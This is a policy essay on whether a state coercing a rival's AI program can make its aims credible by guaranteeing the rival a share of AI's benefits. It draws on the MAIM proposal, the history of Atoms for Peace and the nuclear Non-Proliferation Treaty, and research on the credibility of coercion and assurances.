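# Guaranteeing a Rival State the Benefits of AI While Coercing Its AI Program

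## What is the offer, and what is it meant to show?

A government that fears a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program can try to slow it by using or threatening force. Political scientists call this coercion, in which one state (the coercer) threatens or hurts another (the target) to change its behavior. With AI, the target may believe the coercer wants to keep it poor and weak permanently, even if the coercer only wants to delay a dangerous project. One proposed remedy is a benefit guarantee, in which the coercer promises that the target will still share in the gains from advanced AI if it accepts limits on its own program. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons.

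*Grand Strategy* (2025), from the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep things as they are, from compellence, which aims to change them. A government deters when it warns a rival never to start a project, and compels when it demands that the rival shut down one already under way or open its data centres to inspectors.

### Threatened sabotage: coercion or self-defence?

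In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed the best-known form of coercion over AI, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and hold its rivals at its mercy. Rivals have reason to prevent both outcomes, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that large AI projects are much easier to disable than to protect. They conclude that states that understand this will not race to build superintelligence, just as nuclear powers refrain from a first strike that would bring their own destruction.

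Hendrycks and colleagues hold that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, but they do not trust it to stay stable on its own. They want rivals to say in advance how they would respond to particular acts, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody mistakes a data centre running everyday services for a bid for dominance. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect that states wanting the benefits of more capable AI would have an incentive to accept verification, which would lower the risk of attack.

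It is debatable whether such a threat is coercion or self-defence. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a matter of survival, and in their scheme a state acts only against somebody else's grab for power. The strategist Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings helps their case. As the technologist Eric Drexler retells it in *Coercive Cooperation*, a threat commits a state to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, whereas a warning tells the other side what the state's interests would lead it to do anyway. On its proposers' account, MAIM is closer to a warning.

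Two features of the scheme fit that description badly. A state need not have attacked anyone to become a target; Hendrycks and colleagues say it can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Besides preventing the worst outcomes, they also want the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections, which is compellence. Still, a state can coerce in self-defence, and most coercers probably think they are doing so. The target's leaders have to judge the coercer's motives from outside, and their conclusion is what matters for a benefit guarantee.

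### Why delay can look like impoverishment

A strike meant to delay a rival's AI program looks the same from outside as one meant to impoverish the rival, because both destroy the same chips and buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves explain that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, capital turns into labour, and a country's economic weight comes to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. In *Chips for Peace*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2024) expects strong winner-take-all tendencies. Unless governments redistribute the gains, he writes, the first countries to develop AI may take an outsized share and make it harder for others to catch up.

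Even if a coercer sincerely intended a pause of only five years, it could leave the target's economy permanently smaller relative to its own. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a "dream scenario", which he does not present as a forecast, in which AI helps developing countries grow by 20% a year. Suppose a target's leaders believed something like this, and sabotage held their economy to 5% growth a year for five years while the coercer's grew at 20%. The target's economy would end up about half as large, relative to the coercer's, as it would have been without the sabotage. If it then grew at the coercer's pace, it would never make up the difference.

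The suspicion can arise without a strike. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to advance their models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed. It also warned of "grave danger" from a Chinese lead and called for continued restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, although Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the editors of the state-run Global Times responded within a day that the essay only appeared to concern global security and was in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

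The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of fear-mongering and confrontation and called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", but this was in a separate dispute over American claims that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models.

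In these reactions, officials and state editors may be voicing a suspicion they do not hold, whether to win over other countries or to resist a proposal they dislike for other reasons. They were also responding to an essay that did ask for limits on China's chips, so their words are poor evidence of how Beijing would receive a slowdown proposal without such limits. The reactions do show that the charge of containment is easy to make and that a coercer should expect to face it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

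Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington less than two weeks later. They set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), described the dialogue as a place to exchange views on "risks and benefits". Discussing benefits falls far short of promising to share them. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

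When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the détente. The two governments are discussing common dangers while the United States tightens restrictions on China's supply of chips, and a benefit guarantee is supposed to make that combination less threatening.

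### The terms of the offer

The coercer promises the target's government continuing access to advanced AI services, AI models, or a share of the money they earn. In return, the target accepts specified limits on its own most advanced AI work and lets someone check that it keeps to them. Every coercer has to give the target some assurance that it will escape punishment if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to comply. A benefit guarantee would also let the target keep a claim on the prosperity that its own program might have brought.

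The offer partly compensates the target, which loses less by giving up its program if it still receives some of the benefits. It is also meant to convince the target's leaders that the coercer objects to a dangerous program and not to their country's growth. An offer can support that conclusion only if a coercer with worse intentions would be less likely to make it. Suppose the target's leaders think there is a one in four chance that the coercer has limited aims. If a coercer bent on permanent dominance would make the same offer just as readily, the chance stays at one in four. If such a coercer would make it only half the time, while one with limited aims always would, the chance rises to two in five. A verbal promise alone will not raise it much, since any coercer can make one. The offer has to include terms that a coercer planning to keep the target down would find painful to accept.

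The offer also assumes that the coercing state has AI benefits to share, which limits the cases it fits. Much of the MAIM argument concerns rivals who would sabotage the front-runner, but a state that is behind in AI cannot guarantee the leader the benefits of AI. The offer fits most naturally when the coercer is the leader, or a state close to it, and fears that a follower will lose control of a powerful system or turn it into a weapon. If the follower is the one making the threat, the leader might still share benefits, but it would do so in exchange for being left alone.

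A benefit guarantee works partly like a bribe. But while a bribe can be anything the recipient values, the guarantee promises the particular thing that the coercion seems designed to take away, and so is meant to show the rival something about the coercing state's aims. The resemblance to a bribe still creates a risk. Justen (2024) warns in *Sharing the AI Windfall* that states which expect payment for slowing down may speed up first to have more to bargain with.

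The offer differs from ordinary trade, in which a company sells AI services for profit, asks for no limits on the customer's national program, and may stop when it likes. It also differs from aid to poor countries, which is given because they need it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits, and the motives it lists include inclusive growth and sustainable development. A rival with a serious AI program may be neither poor nor friendly, and it receives the offer because of what it could build.

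### Partners first, rivals later

Most of the thinking behind the offer was about partners. In July 2024 O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies found a club whose members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from outsiders. The benefits would compensate members, particularly in the Global South, for the burdens of regulation. Nonmembers would face export controls on chips and cloud computing, and a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of hardware and software. O'Keefe left open whether China could join, but conceded that if China built an independent chip industry, the scheme would be seriously weakened without China as a member.

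Three months later, Amodei included the rival in the offer, but only after other countries. In Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use that lead to achieve military superiority ("the stick") while offering AI's benefits ("the carrot") to a widening circle of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei calls this exchange "a bit analogous" to Atoms for Peace, the civilian nuclear cooperation program that President Eisenhower announced in 1953. The comparison therefore applies to the countries the coalition wants to win over. The coalition's worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated and would "eventually" be better off taking the same bargain, which for them means giving up the competition.

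The offer is a benefit guarantee in form, since a rival under pressure receives benefits for accepting limits. But Amodei also hopes that the democracies may turn their lead into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991". Leaders in Beijing who already suspect containment could fairly read the offer as payment for accepting second place permanently, and it would then confirm the suspicion it was supposed to change.

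Justen, writing in August 2024, addresses competitors more directly. Justen suggests, for example, that the United States might share narrow AI models useful mainly for defence with a competitor that credibly committed to stopping certain high-risk development. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop building extremely advanced AI, and suggests that the United States might have to share power as well. In this account, the coercion comes largely from China, which might attack American data centres before the American lead became decisive if it expected to be cheated.

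In Drexler's proposal, the rival is under pressure from the start, but the inducement is different. "Coercive cooperation" means pressing an adversary towards an arrangement that serves both sides, when ignorance, institutional habit or distrust keeps the adversary from choosing it. The arrangement is mutual defensive security, in which each side can protect itself but cannot overwhelm the other. Drexler does not propose that one state guarantee another access to its AI. In Drexler's stylised payoffs, each side scores 95 if both choose this arrangement. If one state dominates a restrained rival, it scores 100 and the rival loses 100. If both seek dominance, each faces an uncertain outcome between those extremes. Even with payoffs this favourable to cooperation, a state sure of its rival's restraint would gain five points by cheating, so the arrangement depends heavily on verification. Drexler's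 proposal does share one idea with the benefit guarantee, which is that a coercer's stated intentions are easier to believe when its proposal visibly helps the target.

The offer can fail because the target doesn't believe it or because the target fears becoming dependent. Justen points out that a payment already made is hard to take back, whereas a government can cut off access to a model at any time, so a promise of access needs more credibility. Even if the coercer kept its word, the target would be relying on technology that a rival controls. Lee said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that both governments want to make sure the other cannot gain a technological chokepoint over them. But O'Keefe wants shared benefits to be robust to the recipient's defection, so that no state can break the agreement and keep the chips and models. Access that the coercer can switch off meets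 that requirement, but it also gives the coercer the kind of chokepoint Lee describes.

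## What did Atoms for Peace and the nuclear treaty promise and deliver?

The nuclear precedent for a benefit guarantee began in 1953, when the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology without first asking them to forgo nuclear weapons. The 1968 treaty included both access to the technology and a pledge to forgo the weapons, and scholars still disagree about whether one was given in exchange for the other.

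### Eisenhower's offer

Congress made the whole American nuclear program secret in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, and the rules that followed effectively barred the release of sensitive data on industrial uses as well as weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. But secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union had the secret too, and that the knowledge would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others".

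Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, proposed that the leading nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world". The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower thought the plan's great virtue was that it could start without the suspicions that any attempt at worldwide inspection would provoke.

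One of Eisenhower's aims was to show all peoples that the great powers put "human aspirations first" and armaments second. A benefit guarantee is meant to send a similar message about the coercer's intentions. The 1953 offer was weak evidence of American intentions because it required little of the United States and left it free to go on arming. Eisenhower hoped the plan would begin to shrink the world's atomic stockpiles, but the American stockpile grew more than tenfold by 1960.

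The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) won unanimous approval at the United Nations in October 1956 and began work the next year. Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech* recounts that its founders asked it to both promote peaceful nuclear power and discourage the spread of weapons. The agency never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Most of the early technology passed directly between governments. The United States loosened its secrecy law in 1954, signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries, and supplied research reactors (small reactors for experiments and training) and the enriched uranium to run them. It also trained foreign scientists and engineers.

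Little of the electricity reached the power-starved areas. In *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, Sokolski observed in the 1990s that nuclear power had proved economic only in the most advanced economies of North America, Europe and East Asia. Recipients had promised to use what they received peacefully, but they had not promised to open all their nuclear work to inspectors or to stay out of nuclear weapons work altogether.

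### The exchange, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

Under Article II, each non-nuclear state promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, it accepts IAEA inspections, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that inspectors can check that none goes into bombs. Parties also agree to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards.

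Article IV sets out what these states receive. Its first paragraph protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they keep to the bans on weapons. In the second paragraph, the parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful nuclear energy further, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

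The treaty defines what non-nuclear states must do more precisely than what they are owed. Inspectors check whether a non-nuclear state has undeclared plutonium. But nobody owes that state a particular reactor at a set price by a set date, and no body rules on whether an exchange was as full as possible. Article VI, on disarmament, has no deadline either.

A state that feels cheated can leave the treaty. Article X lets any party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. American officials warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly arm itself, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents. The right to withdraw protects an honest state if the promised benefits don't arrive, but it also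 helps a state that plans to cheat. A benefit guarantee for AI would have the same problem.

### How the peaceful-use clauses got into the text

The treaty's origins go back to 1958, when Ireland proposed at the United Nations that countries study the dangers of spreading nuclear weapons. Under the plan it then developed, nuclear states would keep control of their weapons, while other states would agree not to acquire any and to accept inspection. The plan offered no technology in return, and Sokolski stresses that these commitments were the whole bargain. The Irish argued that every country would be safer with fewer nuclear powers, so none needed a reward for holding back.

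The first American draft, of August 1965, kept to that plan. Its first two articles, reprinted in an official history of the American arms control agency (ACDA), contain only bans on transferring, making or receiving nuclear weapons and on giving or getting help to make them.

By then many governments no longer considered restraint worthwhile for its own sake. They believed they had a right to the bomb and wanted to know what they would get for giving up that right. India's foreign minister complained in 1967 that the treaty would put India at every disadvantage because of its restraint, and China, which had tested a weapon, at none. Brazil wanted to keep the option of using nuclear explosives for large engineering works, and said that accepting the proposed limits meant "renouncing in advance boundless prospects". Sokolski reports that Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, though they had no nuclear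 programs to protect, also refused to be placed in a position of "perpetual inferiority in any field of knowledge".

West Germany already had an advanced nuclear industry and feared that inspectors would steal its commercial secrets. Article III addresses that fear by requiring that safeguards "avoid hampering" economic or technological development. Many of these objections were less about bombs than about being held back economically, and a state facing coercion over AI is likely to suspect that it is being held back in the same way.

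In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward a draft treaty. The governments that then proposed amendments included Brazil, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Romania and Sweden (U.S. Department of State, *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, 2018, contents). Mexico's proposals of September 1967 included a fuller guarantee of peaceful nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* describes how the American negotiator Adrian Fisher and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, worked painstakingly to recast the Mexican wording in terms that both governments could accept.

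The superpowers strengthened Article IV's commitments over successive drafts. An interim version, in an American cable held by the National Security Archive, gives parties a right to take part in the exchange of "scientific and technological information". The final text adds equipment and materials, and obliges parties to facilitate the exchange.

The superpowers resisted wording that would have let recipients hold a supplier to account. Mexico wanted help with peaceful nuclear explosions to be free of political conditions. Under the draft preserved in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments*, such help was not to be withheld "because of extraneous considerations", but the final text has no such phrase. Nigeria's ambassador, Sule Kolo, asked for annual reports to the IAEA on nuclear cooperation. According to the 1968 ENDC record, an American delegate to the Geneva disarmament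 committee replied that the revised Article IV already served that purpose, although the article contains no duty to report. Sokolski records that Spain and Mexico tried and failed in the final debates to create an outright duty to give nuclear-energy aid.

In June, Mexico's delegate, García Robles (1968), told his government in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that the superpowers had accepted some of the late changes proposed by Latin American countries. Argentina and Brazil still would not support the treaty because it banned them from developing peaceful nuclear explosives.

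### Was the treaty a trade?

Diplomats often speak of the treaty as a bargain. At its 2010 review conference, the American Secretary of State, Hillary Clinton, promised to uphold "our end of the basic bargain". New Paradigms Forum's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far* says this reading is probably an "intellectual muddle and historical error".

The political scientist Dane Swango argued in 2014 that Article IV, the treaty's provision on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, did little to persuade countries to join. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a group of reviews, summarizes his argument. The United States conceded little by accepting Article IV, since it was already helping other countries with nuclear energy and went on choosing whom to help according to its wider interests. Countries outside the treaty could still receive American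 technology, so they had little need to join to get it. The offer also appealed most to countries with no nuclear industry, which were not the ones Washington worried about. For a country already able to build a bomb, a duty to share technology might even be a burden.

British archives give Swango some support. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* notes how little attention the negotiators gave to Articles IV and VI. British officials had much more trouble with nuclear sharing inside NATO, the central bans and the future of inspections.

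Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, reply that the promise of civilian technology was essential to winning support for the treaty, whatever Washington's intentions. As evidence, they note that the superpowers began rewriting the draft in the second half of 1967, after other states had objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Some of these states mattered a great deal because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build nuclear weapons within a decade. Stafford and Trager also quote Swango's own observation that nonaligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join a discriminatory system "unless they received something in exchange".

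Both accounts can be true, since Swango focuses mainly on what the United States gave up, and Stafford and Trager on what other governments needed before they would sign. The drafting history supports Stafford and Trager on the narrower point that non-nuclear states demanded the clauses and the superpowers gave way. It is harder to prove that the clauses were "essential", because many signatories also had American or Soviet military protection or wanted their neighbours bound by the same rules, and we can't know what they would have done in 1968 without Article IV. India and Brazil were among the hardest bargainers, but they stayed out of the treaty.

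Swango's point about conditions matters for any later offer of this kind, because a state's incentive to join an agreement depends on how much more it would get by joining than by staying out. A government that could buy nearly the same AI services on the open market gains very little from a guarantee of access to them.

### India's test and the tightening of supply

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. It had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor using American heavy water, both provided for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the treaty, so the test did not break it. But the test showed that a country could get most of the way to a bomb with help meant for civilian science. When making the case for a treaty, Ireland's foreign minister had warned that reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and that governments that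 had it would find it hard to resist pressure at home to go further.

The suppliers had been slow to act on that danger. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist and a reviewer in the collection introduced by Gavin, writes that it took the Indian explosion to alert the United States to the risk in civilian exports. France and West Germany had been offering sensitive technology and looser safeguards as "sweeteners" to win reactor sales. The United States then brought the main exporters together to agree on common rules, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France was the hardest to persuade, while the Soviet Union supported the effort early.

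The new caution soon affected West Germany's 1975 agreement to provide Brazil with power reactors and with plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing can both yield material for bombs. Brazil was outside the treaty, but West Germany maintained that the deal complied with it. American officials pressed both governments, and according to Gavin and colleagues, the deal slowed and was eventually not implemented. The wording of Article IV had not changed since 1968, but suppliers were reading it more narrowly. Although they had good security reasons, a buyer could still conclude that sellers would interpret the promise however suited them at the time.

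The same tightening made the treaty more like the trade that Swango says it was not. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose 2020 study Stafford and Trager cite, found that after 1974 most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. By 1980, Washington was openly using this incentive. GAO's *Evaluation Of U.S. Efforts To Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a report to Congress, lists technical assistance among the inducements to join. According to the report, more than 50 countries were still outside the treaty, and some key governments among them feared that joining would harm the peaceful nuclear programs it promised to help.

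### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

If peaceful nuclear assistance made weapons programs more likely, Atoms for Peace would be a reason to be wary of sharing AI. Several statistical studies have looked for a link by comparing countries over time.

Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) gathered more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Fuhrmann also found, as Stafford and Trager note, that joining the nuclear treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program.

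Matthew Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower kind of transfer, sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb design or with plants that make weapons-grade material. He found that states that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This is unsurprising, and it is weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary reactors and training. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation program and found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to used fuel) were more likely to pursue weapons.

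Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. It found that between 1954 and 2000, states with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Miller accepts that energy programs add to a state's technical ability, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because Miller counted national energy programs, while Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, many of which involved training and research, including research reactors like the one that produced India's plutonium.

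Countries do not receive nuclear help at random, which weakens all this work. A government privately considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 governments are considering a bomb. Fifteen of them get foreign nuclear help, as do 20 of the other 80. If one in five of the governments considering a bomb starts a weapons program, with or without help, and no others do, there will be three programs among the 35 helped countries and one among the 65 others. The helped countries will look more than five times as likely to seek the bomb, even though the help had no effect.

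Researchers adjust for factors such as wealth and military disputes, but they cannot measure what a government privately intends. The same doubt applies to favorable findings about the treaty, because governments that never wanted a bomb had the least reason not to sign. The sample is also small. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and nine have built them, so a few unusual countries can sway the results.

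*The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) describes a robust debate over whether the arrangements centred on the IAEA have done more harm than good. The studies do not settle that debate, but they give some reason to treat broad civilian help differently from help with the few steps that lead most directly to a weapon. Suppliers came to a similar view after 1974.

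### What carries over to AI

The treaty shows that leading powers can offer technology in return for restraint and that many states will accept. Stafford and Trager argue that the nuclear powers made concessions because several countries were close to building a bomb of their own. If so, a state far behind in AI might be offered much less.

But states accepted the nuclear treaty under very different conditions. Negotiators worked on the text for nearly three years, and any government that disliked the result could refuse to sign, as India did. Gavin and colleagues find more pressure behind the nonproliferation system than its admirers usually acknowledge, including American threats of sanctions against allies. Still, the superpowers rarely considered striking nuclear programs, and no one bombed research reactors to speed up the negotiations. A state that accepts a benefit guarantee after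 its data centres are sabotaged may only be trying to avoid more sabotage, so its signature would be poor evidence that it values or believes the offer. The AI proposal more closely resembles cases such as Libya and Iran, in which force or sanctions accompanied the inducements.

Non-nuclear states wanted limits on the nuclear powers as well as technology for themselves, and in Article VI of the treaty they won at least a promise to negotiate. A simple guarantee of AI benefits includes no such promise. Under the current offer, the target limits its most advanced AI work, but the coercer need not limit its own. Judging by what non-nuclear states demanded in 1967, many governments would object to that even if the AI services offered were excellent.

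Verification is harder to carry over to AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, which cannot explode like a bomb, while weapons generally use uranium at around 90%. Inspectors can weigh, sample and seal the material. They have more trouble at enrichment and reprocessing plants, where Sokolski doubts that they could give timely warning of a diversion. AI is difficult to verify from the start, because the same model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison, and no measurement comparable to an enrichment level separates a useful model from a dangerous one. Writing about autonomous weapons, Trager adds that software spreads easily through copying.

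The treaty's drafters could not divide one technology, peaceful nuclear explosives, into safe and dangerous versions, because an explosive for digging canals is physically a bomb. Article V instead promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful explosions under international observation, at a charge that excluded research and development, while the nuclear powers kept the devices. This is much like letting a rival use an AI model over a network while the owner keeps the model itself. Article V was never much of a test of such an arrangement, because peaceful explosions turned out to have almost no economic value, and by the 1990s the countries that had experimented with them had given them up. A promised benefit can become worthless without anybody breaking the promise, and an AI guarantee that named particular models would be obsolete within months.

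Stafford and Trager also acknowledge that nuclear weapons, unlike advanced AI, already existed when states agreed to renounce them. They regard this difference as a simplification that leaves the basic strategic problem intact, but it may matter more to a government deciding whether to sign. In 1968 a state knew roughly what a bomb could do and what it was giving up, while a state that accepts limits on advanced AI has to guess at both.

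The benefits of AI are also larger than those of nuclear power. Nuclear power supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and a country without it can burn gas or build dams. If AI does the work of skilled employees across an economy, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a country has no comparable substitute. The target would therefore want far more compensation for holding back, and providing it would be dangerous for the coercer. A reactor under safeguards adds little to a rival's military strength, but decades of faster economic growth could pay for a much larger army.

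## Why would a coerced state doubt the promise?

A state under threat complies only if it believes both that it will suffer if it defies the coercer and that it will not suffer if it gives in. Schelling made this point in a 1966 passage that *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) builds on. The object of a threat, Schelling wrote, is "to give somebody a choice". A man who says "one more step and I shoot" also implies that he will not shoot if the other person stops. If he means to shoot either way, the other person gains nothing by stopping.

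The implied promise is easier to believe in deterrence, because the coercer is already leaving the target alone. In compellence, the target has to act first and then trust the coercer to stop. In Schelling's example, someone who obeys an order to move back a mile can't tell whether an order to move back a second mile will follow. A demand to shut down an AI project is compellence, so the promise is harder to believe, especially if the sabotage has already begun.

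Powerful states are worse at coercion than their strength would suggest. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025), a political scientist at Brown University, cites counts showing that American threats succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, and another showing that the stronger side got its way in 36% of attempts to compel. This may be partly because governments tend to threaten each other over things the target badly wants to keep. But Pauly thinks policymakers also neglect the promise. The American national security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

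A stronger threat can backfire, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the target would lose 100 from sabotage and 40 from giving up its most advanced AI work. It thinks sabotage is 80% likely if it defies the coercer and 30% likely if it complies. Its expected loss is 80 from defiance and 70 from compliance (40 for the lost work and 30 for the remaining risk of sabotage), so it complies. The coercer then prepares more openly for an attack, and the target's two estimates rise to 95% and 60%. The expected loss is now 95 from defiance and 100 from compliance. The target no longer complies, even though it finds the threat more credible, because the preparations raised its estimate of the risk under compliance by more than its estimate under defiance.

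### Why coercers punish after compliance

When a coercer makes its threat more credible, it makes its promise of restraint less credible. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A state strong enough to punish a target for defiance can also hurt it after it complies. The coercer could reassure the target by putting its own weapons out of reach, but then the target would have less to fear from defying it.

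Pauly gives several reasons why a coercer might punish a state even after getting what it wanted. Many theorists assumed that the promise not to do so would be credible on its own, because punishment uses up the coercer's resources and a coercer that already has what it wanted should have no reason to punish.

The coercer may never have wanted a bargain. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. A coercer may also attack a rival after winning concessions, either because the concessions have weakened it or to make an example of it. In 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even once the crew's release was secure. A government that wanted permanent superiority in AI could accept the shutdown of a rival's largest project and then sabotage the chip factories the rival would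 need to start again.

Even a sincere coercer may have tied several demands to one punishment. If a state uses the same chip embargo to press for limits on AI, an end to cyberespionage and concessions over territory, its target can give way on AI and still get no relief. Pauly proposes a separate punishment for each demand, so that conceding on one brings some relief. Separating the punishments is also some evidence of good faith, because the coercer has to decide which demands matter most and disappoint people at home who care about the rest.

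A coercer can also lose control of its own side. In 1757 a French general agreed terms with the British garrison of Fort William Henry and let it retreat, but his Native allies, whose only pay was plunder, attacked the retreating column. A government's legislature, agencies and allies can also undermine its promises, and Pauly advises coercers to show that they can restrain them. This may be very hard with AI. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, any of several rivals could disable a large project, so a promise from one of them would leave the target exposed to the others.

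Finally, a coercer may change its mind because of what it learns from the concession. A target that opens its data centres to inspectors may reveal a more advanced program than anyone suspected, and the coercer may raise its demands. The inspectors' list of sites would also tell an attacker where to strike. Pauly suggests that coercers share what they already know about the target's activities, so that the target can admit to them without revealing much more. This works for the existence of a program, but probably less well for technical details the coercer can't learn any other way.

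Pauly develops the theory through cases of nuclear coercion. It doesn't require the target to be certain of anything. Conceding is a gamble, and governments will accept worse odds to escape harsher punishment. Some risks also matter more to them than others. A target may accept a deal even if it fears the coercer will cheat in ten years, but it has little reason to do so if it expects the attacks to continue next month.

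### Power and a record of restraint

Cebul and colleagues trace the same tension to the balance of power. A stronger state is more likely to win a fight, so its threats are easier to believe. But its strength also makes it better able to start another confrontation later, so the target may see today's demand as the first of many. The theory therefore makes no general prediction about whether more power helps a coercer.

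It does predict that a reputation for restraint helps. A state earns one by keeping the agreements it has forced on others and not returning with new demands, which is evidence that its aims are limited. A state with this reputation also has something to lose by cheating, since it may need other targets to believe it in future. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it. They credit his restraint with delaying an alliance between France and Russia.

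To test the theory, the researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu, and threatens to put pressure on American forces nearby. The researchers randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that, according to experts, the United States had military superiority in the region, and others read that China did. Some also read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement dividing another group of islands with Vietnam, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

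Respondents acted as policy advisers. They judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused the demand, and how likely if it conceded. They then recommended a response, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

On five-point scales, Chinese military superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. A record of restraint made the assurance about 0.35 points more credible and had no detectable effect on the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. These effects were in the predicted direction but modest. Ratings of the assurance's credibility had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and China's record with Vietnam alone explained only about 2% of the variation.

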